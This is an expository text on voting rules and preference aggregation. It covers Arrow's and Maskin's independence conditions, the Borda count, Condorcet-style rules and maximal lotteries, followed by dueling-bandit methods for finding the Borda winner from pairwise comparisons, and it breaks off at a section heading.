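The best-known objection to the Borda count comes from the economist Kenneth Arrow. His condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires the result between two options to depend only on how each person ranks those two. The Borda count violates it even if the list of options stays the same. Of the 100 people in the running example, 30 rank the options A, D, B, C. Suppose these 30 change their minds about D and rank the options A, B, C, D. Nobody has changed how they rank A against B, but B gains 30 points and now beats A by 200 to 195.

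Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule satisfies both independence and four other conditions. Those four require the rule to work for every combination of rankings, always produce a ranking, agree with any unanimous preference, and not let one person dictate the result. Majority voting between pairs satisfies independence, but it doesn't always produce a ranking, because majorities can cycle. The Borda count satisfies the other four conditions but not independence.

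It is less clear why anyone should insist on independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) notes that scholars have said little to justify it. Arrow's own example was a candidate who dies after the vote. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on what voters thought of the dead candidate. But that example removes an option without changing anyone's preferences, while Arrow's condition compares cases with the same options and different preferences. The philosopher Bengt Hansson argued in 1973 that Arrow had confused two conditions, though others disagree. In the running example, removing D corresponds to the candidate's death, while moving D down on 30 ballots shows a violation of the condition Arrow actually used.

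Arrow later argued that we can observe preferences only among available options. This may be a reason to ignore unavailable options, but D is available, and we know how people rank it. The political scientist Gerry Mackie makes a similar point about the word "irrelevant". In the US presidential election of 2000, it made sense to ignore how voters ranked George Washington, who wasn't running. But Ralph Nader was on the ballot, so how voters ranked him could be relevant to comparing Al Gore and George W. Bush.

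Strategic voting is a better reason to require independence. If the result between A and B depends only on how people rank those two, nobody can hurt A against B by pretending to like D. The political scientist Iain McLean therefore wants voting rules to satisfy the condition and warns that without it "you have gross manipulability". This objection to the Borda winner is serious in a contested election but weak if the people comparing the options have no stake in the result.

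### Maskin's weaker condition

The economist Eric Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's condition is too strict because it excludes evidence about how strongly people prefer one option to another. In the running example, 30 of the 100 people rank A above D and D above B. Maskin would take D's position as a sign that they strongly prefer A to B. Removing D reduces A's score relative to B's by one point for each of these 30 people. A goes from leading B by 25 points to trailing by 5, which changes the winner.

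His justification is statistical. Suppose we have no reason to expect any one of three options to be better than another, or any two to be especially similar. Then the gap in value between a person's first and last choices must, on average, be larger than the gap between neighboring choices. For example, if the person's values for the options are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average gap is 1/2 between first and last and 1/4 between neighbors.

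Maskin therefore proposes a weaker condition that lets the result between two options also depend on how many other options each person ranks between them. He proves that the Borda count is the only ranking method that meets this condition and six others. Nearly all standard voting rules meet those six, except majority voting when it cycles. The first five require the rule to handle every combination of rankings, treat people alike, treat options alike, respond positively when an option gains support, and have no sudden jumps. The sixth, a much milder version of Young's consistency, requires that if separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, the top option also comes first when the groups vote together.

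The proof is simplest for a population in which everyone holds one of Condorcet's three rankings: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. Anyone who prefers A to B ranks them next to each other, and anyone who prefers B to A ranks C between them, so only the share who prefer A to B can affect which of the two finishes higher. If a third of the people hold each ranking, symmetry requires a tie. Two thirds then prefer A to B, so A needs more than two thirds to finish above B. This rule is the Borda count, which gives A more points than B exactly when less than a third of the people rank the options B, C, A. For this population the Borda count even satisfies Arrow's original condition.

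The weaker condition alone does not single out the Borda count. With three options, Gendler (2024), in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*, constructed rules that satisfy it and other sensible requirements but are far from the Borda count. Maskin's theorem also assumes infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extended the theorem to finite groups by adding an axiom that small changes in preferences should not affect the result too much. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) proves a version for finite groups with at least four options.

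Maskin says that his condition still rules out spoilers, but he defines them narrowly. He counts an option as a spoiler only if moving it from the bottom of some voters' rankings to the top changes the result between two other options. That can't happen in a Borda count, because an option at the bottom or top is never between the other two. D has its effect by moving from last place to a place between A and B, which his definition doesn't cover.

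His statistical argument also fails for near-duplicates. If we know that an option is a flawed copy of B, we should expect people to rank it just below B. Its position between B and A is then no evidence of how strongly they prefer B to A, but the Borda count still gives B the extra point. The argument also assumes that each person can rank the options, so it doesn't support using the Borda count for a person whose own preferences cycle. For her, there may be no fact about which options lie between A and B.

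### Does a large majority mean a strong preference?

The 0.90 probability that people choose A over D doesn't tell us how much better they think A is. The 100 people who rank X, Y and Z could have very different feelings without changing a single ballot. Suppose that we could measure how much each option is worth to them on a common scale:

| | Worth to each of the 60 (X, Y, Z) | Worth to each of the 40 (X, Y, Z) | Total for X | Total for Y |
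|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Case 1** | 10, 9, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 600 | 940 |
| **Case 2** | 10, 1, 0 | 8, 10, 9 | 920 | 460 |

The rankings and the preference matrix are the same in both cases, so the Borda count chooses Y in both. Y has the higher total in the first case, but X has twice Y's total in the second. Arrow would have rejected both totals, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's satisfaction to another's. But the Borda count also weighs one person's preferences against another's. As Maskin notes, one person who ranks X two places above Y exactly cancels two people who rank Y one place above X.

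Some arguments for the Borda winner don't depend on how strongly people feel. It has the best chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, and it satisfies Young's axioms. But the claim that it is a better compromise than the majority's favorite does depend on strength of preference, as does part of the appeal of the T-shirt example. Jamieson and colleagues describe design 2 as "significantly preferred" to the eight designs that it always beats, but everyone might prefer it only slightly, while the 51% who choose design 1 might love it.

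When one person answers the same question many times, a high probability of choosing one option is better evidence of a strong preference, because people choose less consistently when two options are nearly equal. In a group, a probability near one half may mean that everyone is almost indifferent, or that two halves of the group strongly disagree. We could ask people how much they prefer one option to another, but Maskin points out that this would give them a reason to exaggerate even when there are only two options.

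## Which other rules give an answer when preferences cycle?

The Borda count averages each row of the preference matrix, but there are other ways to turn the matrix into a choice. Some rules count how many others each option beats, some look only at its worst defeat, and some discard the narrowest majorities until the rest form a ranking. A choice can also be random. In the running example, the main rules give these results:

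| Rule | With D | Without D | What the winner has |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Borda** | A | B | The best average result |
| **Copeland** | A, B and C tie | A, B and C tie | The most wins |
| **Minimax** | A | A | The mildest worst defeat |
| **Ranked pairs** | A | A | First place once the narrowest conflicting majorities are gone |
| **Black** | A | B | A win over every other option or, failing that, the best average |
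| **Nanson** | A | A | An above-average result in every round of elimination |
| **Maximal lottery** | A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 | A 4/7, B 1/7, C 2/7 | Odds that no option beats on average |

With D, every rule that produces a single winner chooses A. Without D, they split between A and B.

### Counting wins

Copeland's rule chooses the option that beats the most others. A, B and C each beat D and one other option, so they tie with two wins each. Without D, they tie with one win each. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) points out that the rule produces a tie in every three-way cycle. The rule ignores the size of each majority, so B's 70% win over C counts the same as C's 55% win over A.

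In *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026) trace the rule back to Ramon Llull, whose nuns may have used it to elect their abbess. One clear advantage it has over the Borda count is that an option that loses to all the others can't change the result, because it gives each of them exactly one win.

### Discarding the narrowest majorities

Minimax picks the option whose worst defeat is narrowest. In their worst defeats, A loses to C 45% to 55%, B loses to A 40% to 60%, C loses to B 30% to 70%, and D loses to A 10% to 90%, so A wins.

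Condorcet reached the same answer for three options with a different method. When the majorities cycle, he proposed dropping the smallest one and following the other two. Here that means dropping the majority for C over A, which leaves A over B and B over C.

Tideman's ranked pairs rule extends this idea to any number of options. It goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and keeps each one unless it conflicts with those already kept. In the example, it keeps A over D (90%), then B over C and C over D (70% each), then A over B and B over D (60% each). These give the order A, B, C, D. The last majority, C over A (55%), conflicts with that order, so the rule discards it.

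The size of the majorities can also decide between the three orders from the first section, which each contradict one majority. Among 100 people, the order A, B, C, D contradicts a majority won by 10 votes; B, C, A, D contradicts one won by 20; and C, A, B, D contradicts one won by 40. Kemeny's rule picks the order for which the margins of the contradicted majorities add up to the least, which again puts A first. But the rule is much harder to calculate, because a direct search has to score every possible order, and ten options can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

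*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (Brandt, Dong and Peters, 2024) shows that minimax, ranked pairs, Kemeny's rule and several others always agree when there are three options. In a three-way cycle, each option loses once, and these rules choose the one that lost by the smallest margin. The paper also shows that, with three options, a rule must choose from the minimax winners if it always chooses a Condorcet winner when one exists, never gives a voter a better result for staying at home, and gives the same result if we duplicate every voter. This is a reason to choose A over B in the cycle, but only for someone who already accepts that a Condorcet winner should always win.

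With more options, the rules can disagree. Suppose A, B and C each beat D with a probability of only 0.54. D still loses to every other option, but its worst defeat is narrower than A's, so minimax chooses D. Tideman gives an election with 27 voters in which this happens. This mistake can't happen under ranked pairs, because every majority involving D goes against D. None of those majorities can be part of a cycle, so D always finishes last.

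Tideman designed ranked pairs to handle near-duplicates as well. When he ran for class treasurer at age 12, he nominated his opponent's best friend to split her vote, and he won with 13 votes to their 12 and 11. The original rule could still go wrong in some elections with ties, but *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989) fixed this with a special tie-breaking procedure. In the running example, adding a flawed copy of B makes B the Borda winner, but ranked pairs still chooses A.

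No rule has every attractive property, however. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no rule can meet all four of the conditions below. Four well-known rules each fail exactly one:

| Condition | Rule that fails only this one |
|---|---|
| An option that beats every other is the only winner. | Borda |
| An option that loses to every other never wins. | Minimax |
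| An extra voter who ranks a winner first can't make it lose. | Ranked pairs |
| One extra voter can always break a tie in favor of any of the tied options. | Split Cycle |

Split Cycle discards the narrowest majority in each cycle, and every option left undefeated wins. Holliday's proof uses five options. With three options, minimax meets all four conditions.

### Combining majorities with Borda scores

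Black's method, the compromise from the last section, uses the Borda count only when there is no Condorcet winner. The example has no Condorcet winner, so Black's method uses the Borda count, and removing D changes its choice from A to B.

Edward Nanson, a mathematician in Melbourne, proposed a different combination in 1882. His method removes every option whose Borda score is average or below, recalculates the scores for those that remain, and repeats. The average is always 0.5, so the rounds go as follows:

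| Round | A | B | C | D | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.567 | 0.517 | 0.267 | D |
| 2 | 0.525 | 0.550 | 0.425 | – | C |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.400 | – | – | B |

B leads in the second round but loses to A when only those two are left. A Condorcet winner always scores above average, so Nanson's method never removes it. In a three-way cycle with majorities of different sizes, Nanson's method also agrees with minimax. The option that won the narrowest contest (here C) lost its other contest by a larger margin, so it scores below average and is removed. The option it beat (here A) then wins.

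Tideman notes, however, that under Nanson's method a winning option can become a loser if one voter moves it up on their ballot and nothing else changes.

### A game with two players

Whichever of A, B and C we choose, a majority would prefer one of the others. The maximal lottery responds by choosing at random. Its odds come from a game in which two players each secretly name an option. A randomly chosen person then says which of the two they prefer, and the player who named it wins. A player who always names A will lose 55% of the time to an opponent who notices and names C, so it is better to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

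A maximal lottery gives each option i a probability q(i) such that, for every option j the opponent might name,

Σ q(i) × p(i,j) ≥ 1/2

where the sum covers all options i, and p(j,j) counts as 1/2. A player who uses it wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does. If there is a Condorcet winner, the only maximal lottery is to choose it every time.

Such a lottery always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 and which has no special connection with the minimax voting rule. In a game like this one, the theorem says that a player who must announce their lottery first can guarantee the same chance of winning as one who hears the opponent's lottery before choosing. The second player can win half the time by copying the opponent's lottery, an argument that Cai and colleagues use for a more general game. So the first player must also have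 a lottery that wins at least half the time. The proof doesn't depend on where the preference probabilities come from, so it also covers a person whose own preferences cycle.

### Calculating the odds

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery must break even against each of them. When the opponent names A, B falls short of one half by 0.10 and C exceeds it by 0.05, so

0.10 × b = 0.05 × c

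which means that c is twice b. When the opponent names B, A exceeds one half by 0.10 and C falls short by 0.20, so a must be twice c. The odds of A, B and C are therefore 4 to 1 to 2, or 4/7, 1/7 and 2/7. We can check them against every option:

| Opponent | Chance that the lottery wins |
|---|---|
| **A** | (4 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.55) / 7 = 0.50 |
| **B** | (4 × 0.60 + 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.30) / 7 = 0.50 |
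| **C** | (4 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.70 + 2 × 0.50) / 7 = 0.50 |
| **D** | (4 × 0.90 + 1 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.70) / 7 = 0.80 |

No option beats the lottery on average, so no random mixture of options does either. The lottery ties with A, B and C and beats D, so any lottery that includes D would lose to it and can't be maximal. Removing D therefore wouldn't change the result.

If we also draw two options independently from the lottery and ask a random person to choose between them, the result has the same probabilities as the lottery itself, 4/7 for A, 1/7 for B and 2/7 for C. Larger problems require a computer, which can solve them efficiently with linear programming, a standard optimization method.

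### Odds are not grades

In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, so it doesn't measure the option's quality. B has the highest Borda score of the three but the lowest probability, because the contest between C and A is close.

If 65% of people preferred C to A, instead of 55%, C's probability would fall from 29% to 22%, even though C had only become more popular. B's would rise from 14% to 33%, although nobody had changed their mind about B. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) warns that small changes in the population can change the lottery's probabilities even when the majority in each pair still prefers the same option.

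The lottery's probabilities can also jump when a majority reverses. If 51% preferred C to A, C would still have a 32% chance. If only 49% did, A would be the Condorcet winner and C would have no chance.

### Discovering the same lottery again and again

The mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965. His version used only which option wins each pair, so it would give A, B and C a probability of one third each. That lottery is not maximal once we count the size of the majorities, because B beats it with probability 0.533. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently proposed the idea and accounted for the size of the majorities. According to Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, economists, mathematicians, political scientists and computer scientists have since rediscovered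 it or variants of it.

The maximal lottery reappeared in machine learning as the "von Neumann winner" in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, 2015). The paper studies systems such as search engines, which can show a user two sets of results, record which one the user prefers, and use information about the user to choose better results next time. Such a system may consider many strategies that are identical in practice. Extra copies can change the Borda winner, but they don't affect the maximal lottery in this way. Two exact copies of C would share C's probability of 2/7, and a flawed copy of B that everyone likes less than B would get zero probability. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes training language models towards such a lottery.

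Random choice also eases the conflict between Borda and Condorcet. In the last section's example with 11 voters, consistency required Q to win even though P was the Condorcet winner. Maximal lotteries select Q with certainty for the first five voters, but give each option a probability of one third for the other six. Because the two groups' lotteries differ, consistency no longer prevents P from winning.

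Brandl and colleagues proved that, given basic conditions such as continuity, maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies a form of consistency and handles near-duplicates properly. They call this "one possible resolution of the historic dispute". They described a population by the share of people with each ranking, and Brandl and Brandt (2026) extended the proof to finite groups of voters in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*.

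But the lottery's guarantee holds only before the draw. One time in seven it picks B, and 60% of people would then prefer A. Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a US president this way would be highly controversial. They think it is better suited to repeated decisions, such as where a group of coworkers eats lunch. The group could vote once and hold a draw before each lunch. Over many lunches, it would go to A about four times in seven, to C twice and to B once.

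### Choosing a rule

We can compare the rules by a single standard if we assume more about the voters. Cai and colleagues assume that voters and options are points in a space, and that everyone prefers the options nearer to them. A rule can use only the preferences, not the distances. Its "distortion" is the largest possible ratio of the voters' average distance from its choice to their average distance from the best option. Distortion is 5 for Copeland's rule and 3 for maximal lotteries, and no rule that uses only the preference matrix can guarantee less than 3. Cai and colleagues reach 2.1248 with a different lottery that uses people's full rankings, and no rule can do better than about 2.1126. These worst-case figures are of little help with someone whose own preferences cycle, since distances would give her a ranking.

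When preferences cycle, no option beats all the others. That alone doesn't determine which rule to use, because the choice also depends on whether we care about average results, worst defeats or the number of wins. Sometimes the circumstances help us choose. If a committee must hire one person and won't draw lots, neither Copeland's three-way tie nor the maximal lottery will help. If the records show only which option won each pair, we can't use rules that depend on the size of the majorities. If anyone can add options to the list, ranked pairs or a maximal lottery is safer than a rule that uses Borda scores.

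## How many comparisons does it take to find the Borda winner?

The rules in the last section all assume we know the preference probabilities. In practice we have to estimate them from comparisons, and 100 options make 4,950 pairs. Finding the Borda winner is easier than it looks from the number of pairs, because we need only each option's Borda score, which we can estimate without estimating the probability for any single pair accurately.

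### Comparing with a random opponent

An option's Borda score is its chance of beating a random opponent, so we can estimate it by repeatedly comparing the option with another one, drawn at random each time. The option's share of wins approaches the score as the number of comparisons grows. Jamieson and colleagues call this the Borda reduction because it reduces the search for the Borda winner to the well-studied problem of finding the slot machine that pays out most often.

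The number of comparisons depends on the gaps between the scores. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so a gap half as large takes four times as many to detect. In the running example, A has the highest score, and these are the approximate numbers of comparisons that A and each rival would need for A to have more wins 95% of the time:

| Rival | Gap to A's score | Comparisons for each of the two |
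|---|---|---|
| **B** | 0.083 | 200 |
| **C** | 0.133 | 80 |
| **D** | 0.383 | 10 |

A sensible method therefore stops testing D early and spends most of its comparisons on A and B. The total cost is roughly proportional to

Σ 1 / (B(w) − B(i))²

where w is the Borda winner and the sum covers all the other options. A further factor grows slowly with how certain we want to be. In the example, the sum is 144 + 56 + 7 = 207, and B alone accounts for about 70% of it. If adding options doesn't make the gaps smaller, the total grows in proportion to the number of options, not the number of pairs.

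Choosing the pairs more cleverly doesn't help much in general. Jamieson and colleagues proved that, when all the preference probabilities lie between 3/8 and 5/8, any method that works for all such preferences needs a number of comparisons proportional to the same sum. The proof takes a losing option and raises its chances of beating the others just enough to make it the winner. A method that is right both before and after this change must compare the option often enough to detect the change, which takes about 1/gap² comparisons.

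### When a few opponents make the difference

We need fewer comparisons if we know something about the pattern of the preferences. Suppose X and Y are the two best of 100 options and tie with each other. They do equally well against every other option except Z, which X beats with probability 0.90 and Y with probability 0.50. X's Borda score is higher by 0.40/99, or about 0.004. With random opponents, we would need tens of thousands of comparisons for each of X and Y to detect this gap, because only one opponent in 99 is Z. If we compared them only with Z, ten comparisons each would be enough.

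We don't know in advance which opponent is Z, but we can look for it by comparing both X and Y 50 times with each of the 98 others. This takes 9,800 comparisons, and Z would usually stand out. Jamieson and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm. In each round, it draws a random opponent and compares it with every remaining option. It drops an option if another has a clearly higher score, or if another does clearly better against the few opponents where the two differ most. For one family of preferences like those of X and Y, they proved that the number of comparisons grows roughly as n log n for n options, instead of n² with random opponents alone.

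The shortcut works only if the differences against the other opponents are small in total. If Y did better than X by 0.005 against each of the other 97 options, these advantages would add up to 0.485, more than X's advantage of 0.40 against Z. Y would be the Borda winner, but a method that compared X and Y only against Z would choose X.

Jamieson and colleagues tested the algorithm on two web-search datasets, which have 136 and 46 features describing how well a document matches a search. Each feature ranks documents in its own way, and these rankings were the options. A ranking won a comparison if it put two random documents in the same order as human ratings did and the other ranking didn't. The first dataset had no Condorcet winner, and in the second the Condorcet winner had the second-highest Borda score.

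The algorithm found the Borda winner in every run and, at best, needed half as many comparisons as a method that only compares options with random opponents. But the researchers removed one option from the first dataset because its score was too close to the winner's. They also made the algorithm drop options much sooner than their proof allows, so its perfect record is encouraging, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

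### When every option shown has a cost

Counting comparisons makes sense if paid testers make them before anyone uses the result. But a search engine that learns from its users shows them both options in every comparison, and a bad option wastes their time even if the comparison is informative. The dueling bandit problem models this situation. In each of T rounds, a learner picks two options and finds out only which one the user prefers.

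Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, measure the cost of showing options x and y by how far their average Borda score falls below the winner's:

r = B(w) − (B(x) + B(y)) / 2

The learner's regret is the sum of these amounts over all T rounds. (Wu and colleagues don't divide by two, so their figures are twice as large.) In the running example, showing A with B adds 0.042 to the regret, A with D adds 0.192, and C with D adds 0.258. Showing A with itself adds no regret but gives the learner no information. In practice, it means the learner has stopped comparing and simply uses A.

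Choosing opponents at random adds a lot of regret. Suppose a learner already knows that A is best but still compares it with a random opponent every round. The other three options have an average score of 0.45, so each round adds (0.65 − 0.45)/2 = 0.10 to the regret, and a million rounds add 100,000. Wu and colleagues point out that standard methods could keep regret to about √T if it counted only the first option. Because it counts both options, the random-opponent method's regret grows in proportion to T.

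### Why good options need bad opponents

Ceasing to show options once we know they are bad can lead to the wrong choice, because an option's Borda score depends partly on its results against bad options. In the running example, A leads because of its results against D, so a learner that dropped D would choose B.

Saha and colleagues use an extreme version of this problem to prove how large the regret must be. Half of the options are good and half are bad. Any two good options tie, and so do any two bad ones. A good option beats a bad one with probability 0.90, except that one good option, the Borda winner, does so with probability 0.90 + ε, where ε is small. With many options, the good ones score about 0.7 and the bad ones about 0.3, so the learner has these choices:

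| Options shown | Chance that the first wins | Cost | Helps to find the winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two good** | 0.50 | Almost nothing | No |
| **A good and a bad** | 0.90, or 0.90 + ε for the winner | About 0.2 | Yes |
| **Two bad** | 0.50 | About 0.4 | No |

Only comparisons between a good option and a bad one are informative, and each adds as much regret as the last. In an ordinary bandit problem, the learner can drop bad options and keep learning from the good ones, so learning adds less regret over time.

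This hard case contains no cycle. The winner ties with the other good options and beats all the bad ones, so a ranking with ties agrees with every majority. The case is hard because direct contests between the good options don't show which has the highest Borda score. The case violates strong stochastic transitivity because the winner does better than the other good options against bad opponents but not against good ones.

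The difficulty arises only with three or more options. With two, the only informative comparison is between the winner and its rival, and it adds regret equal to half the gap between their scores. When the gap is smaller, the learner needs more comparisons, but each one adds less regret.

### Balancing learning against using what we know

A short calculation shows what a fixed cost per comparison does to the regret. Suppose that the learner makes N informative comparisons, each costing about 1, and then shows its apparent winner for the remaining rounds. After N comparisons, its estimates are off by about 1/√N, so it may lose about that much in each later round. Its total regret is then about

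N + T/√N

For a million rounds, this gives:

| Comparisons (N) | Cost of learning | Later loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 | 32,600 |
| 6,300 | 6,300 | 12,600 | 18,900 |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 4,500 | 54,500 |

The middle row has the smallest possible total. In general, the total is smallest when N = (T/2)^(2/3), where it is about 1.9 × T^(2/3). If learning caused smaller losses as the estimates improved, as in an ordinary bandit problem, the learner might lose only about 1/√t in round t. Its total loss would then be proportional to √T, which is 1,000 for a million rounds if we ignore constants. Halving the average loss per round takes eight times as many rounds when the total grows as T^(2/3), but only four times as many when it grows as √T.

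The T^(2/3) rate describes the worst case, in which the winner's lead is small enough to be hard to detect but still large enough to matter. For K options and T rounds, this lead is about (K/T)^(1/3), or 0.016 with four options and a million rounds. A learner would detect a larger lead sooner and lose less by missing a smaller one.

A's lead of 0.083 in the running example is well above this. Suppose a learner compares each option with about 650 random opponents. These 2,600 rounds have an average regret of 0.15, which adds up to 390, and they leave about a one-in-a-thousand chance of choosing B. Choosing B would add about 83,000 to the regret over the remaining rounds, so the risk of this mistake adds about 83 to the expected regret. The total is under 500, far less than the worst-case estimate of 18,900.

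More generally, if the winner leads every other option by at least Δ, and Δ doesn't shrink as T grows, Saha and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret is proportional to K/Δ², apart from a factor that grows with the logarithm of T. In ordinary bandit problems, the corresponding figure is K/Δ. Reducing the lead from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the regret by 100, compared with 10 in an ordinary bandit problem.

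### How the regret grows with the number of options

Knowing something about the options in advance helps when there are many of them. Wu and colleagues assume that each pair of options has d known features, such as differences in price or genre, and that the preference probability depends on a weighted sum of these features. The learner then has to find only the d weights, even if it has no comparisons for most of the pairs.

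Because the features belong to pairs, the preferences can still cycle, even with a single feature. Suppose the feature equals 1 for A against B, B against C, and C against A, and −1 for the same pairs in reverse. With a weight of 0.405 and the logistic formula from the Bradley-Terry model, each option beats the next with probability 0.60.

The best achievable growth rates, ignoring logarithms of T, are:

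| Assumption | Regret grows as |
|---|---|
| K options, no restriction on preferences | K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) |
| d features per pair, possibly a huge number of options | d^(2/3) × T^(2/3) |
| One score per option, based on d features | d × √T |

Saha and colleagues proved the first rate and Wu and colleagues proved the second. Both groups also gave an algorithm that nearly reaches their rate. If the number of options K isn't exponentially large in the number of features d, Wu and colleagues' algorithm can also achieve (d log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3), which grows more slowly with d.

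Wu and colleagues extended the hard case to prove their lower limit. Each good option has a code of d plus and minus signs, and the more of these signs match a hidden code of the same length, the more often the option beats bad ones. The learner has to discover the hidden code, which it can do only by comparing good options with bad ones.

The √T rate in the last row comes from earlier research that Wu and colleagues discuss. It requires each option to have a single score, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A ranking alone is not enough, since even the hard case has one. With single scores, an option with a higher score does better against every opponent, including the other leading options. The learner can therefore learn from comparing the leaders with one another, which adds little regret.

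A learner can also achieve a √T rate by aiming for a Condorcet winner, if there is one, and measuring regret by how often that winner would beat the options shown. In the hard case, the good options all tie with the winner, so showing them adds no regret. The learner avoids the difficulty only because it isn't looking for the option with the highest average win rate.

These rates describe how quickly regret grows, not how large it is. The upper limit that Saha and colleagues prove for their algorithm's regret is 6 × (K log K)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). With 128 options and a million rounds, this comes to about 512,000, but a learner that chose pairs at random in their hard case would have a regret of only about 200,000. The lower limit is also loose. With six features and a million rounds, the proof by Wu and colleagues shows only that some preferences force a regret of at least about 650. The estimate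 of 18,900 illustrates the tradeoff, and real regret could be well above or below it.

### Explore, then commit

Because learning never gets cheaper in the hard case, there is no advantage in mixing it with using the apparent winner. The algorithm by Wu and colleagues therefore does all its learning first:

1. It compares pairs drawn at random, to make sure that the data contain some information about every feature.
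2. It calculates which pairs to compare, and how often, to make its least certain prediction as accurate as possible.
3. It makes these comparisons and finds the weights that make all the results so far most likely.
4. It uses the weights to predict every preference probability, including those for pairs it has never compared, and averages the predictions to estimate each Borda score.
5. It shows the option with the highest estimate, paired with itself, in every remaining round.

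A simpler version ignores the features, compares every option equally often with random opponents, and then commits to the one with the most wins. For 128 options and a million rounds, the formula Wu and colleagues use gives 1,045 comparisons per option, so the learning stage takes about 134,000 rounds, or 13% of the total.

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithm against three others: this simpler version, the random-opponent method, and the algorithm by Saha and colleagues. They ran each one 50 times, with a million rounds per run. The first test used their hard case with six signs, which gives 64 good options and 64 bad ones. Their algorithm ended with lower regret than the other three, and the random-opponent method's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, as the theory predicts.

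This test was easier than the worst case in the proof. The best option led the next by about 0.042, while the proof uses a lead of less than 0.001 for the same number of features and rounds. The result shows that features help when the winner has a clear lead, but the test didn't cover the worst case that makes T^(2/3) unavoidable.

The second test used EventTime, a dataset in which crowd workers compared 100 historical events in pairs. The new algorithm again had the lowest regret of the methods that assume fixed preferences. But the algorithms received simulated answers, which Wu and colleagues generated from preference probabilities they had estimated from the workers' answers. They also created the features artificially, giving pairs with the same probability the same features, and made sure that the features predicted the probabilities well. A real system would have to find informative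 features without knowing the probabilities, so an algorithm would probably gain less from features in practice than in this test.

Lee, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *GL-LowPopArt*, reduce the amount to learn in a different way. They describe each option by its own features and predict a comparison from how the two options' features interact. With 20 features per option, there are 400 possible interactions. If a few underlying patterns account for all of them, the learner needs fewer comparisons than if it treated each interaction as a separate feature. Their algorithm has a better guarantee than applying Wu and colleagues' method directly, but its regret still grows as T^(2/3).

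### When preferences change

All these methods can fail if people's preferences change after the learner commits. Saha and colleagues designed their main algorithm for the extreme case, in which the preference probabilities may be completely different in every round. It gives each option a probability of being shown, draws the two options for each comparison independently, and gradually raises the probabilities of those that do well, without ever committing.

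This makes strong options appear more often as opponents, which would distort the Borda scores. The algorithm corrects for this by giving more weight to results that it was unlikely to see. If x and y have probabilities q(x) and q(y) of being drawn, a win for x over y adds

1 / (K × q(x) × q(y))

to the running total for x. With four options, suppose that the algorithm draws A with probability 0.7 and D with probability 0.1. A win for A over D then adds about 3.6 to A's total, while a win for A over another copy of itself adds about 0.5. On average, every opponent counts equally. But rare opponents make the estimates very noisy, so the algorithm must keep showing every option from time to time, including bad ones.

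The learner's regret still grows only as K^(1/3) × T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, which matches the worst case for fixed preferences. However, Saha and colleagues measure this regret against the single option with the best average over all T rounds. If A is best for the first half and B for the second, a learner could match either one's overall average and still show the wrong option half the time.

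Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, set a harder standard by comparing the learner with whichever option is best in each round. Suppose that preferences stay fixed for L periods of equal length and change between them. A learner that started again in each period would have a regret proportional to

L × K^(1/3) × (T/L)^(2/3) = L^(1/3) × K^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

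Eight periods instead of one would therefore double the regret. Suk and Agarwal proved that no algorithm can do better in general, and they designed one that nearly achieves this rate without knowing when the changes happen or how many there are.

The algorithm's guarantee counts a new period only once every option has, at some point in the current one, fallen well behind the best option of the moment. "Well behind" means a total shortfall of at least K^(1/3) × n^(2/3) over n rounds. Swaps in first place between two nearly equal options don't count, because a learner can stay with either one and lose little.

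A learner often won't know whether preferences will change. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) gives an algorithm for this case. It starts by assuming that preferences are fixed. It compares every pair to set a baseline, then tests options against random opponents and eliminates those with low scores. It also keeps making occasional random comparisons. If the results for any pair drift too far from the baseline, it switches permanently to a method like that of Saha and colleagues.

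If preferences are fixed and the gaps between scores don't shrink, the regret grows only with powers of log T. If preferences change arbitrarily, it grows as T^(2/3), again compared with the best single option. This flexibility requires a long first stage to set the baseline. With a million planned rounds, that stage takes about 2,800 rounds for four options but would take about 2.6 million for 100, so the learner would run out of rounds before it could eliminate any option. Akash and colleagues suggest that assuming some structure in the preferences, such as features, could shorten this stage.

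Their algorithm also works for systems that show more than two options at once and learn only which one the user chose. But it fills all the places with copies of two options, so it gains nothing from the extra ones. No one yet knows whether a learner could use the extra places to find the Borda winner faster.

### When one choice affects the next

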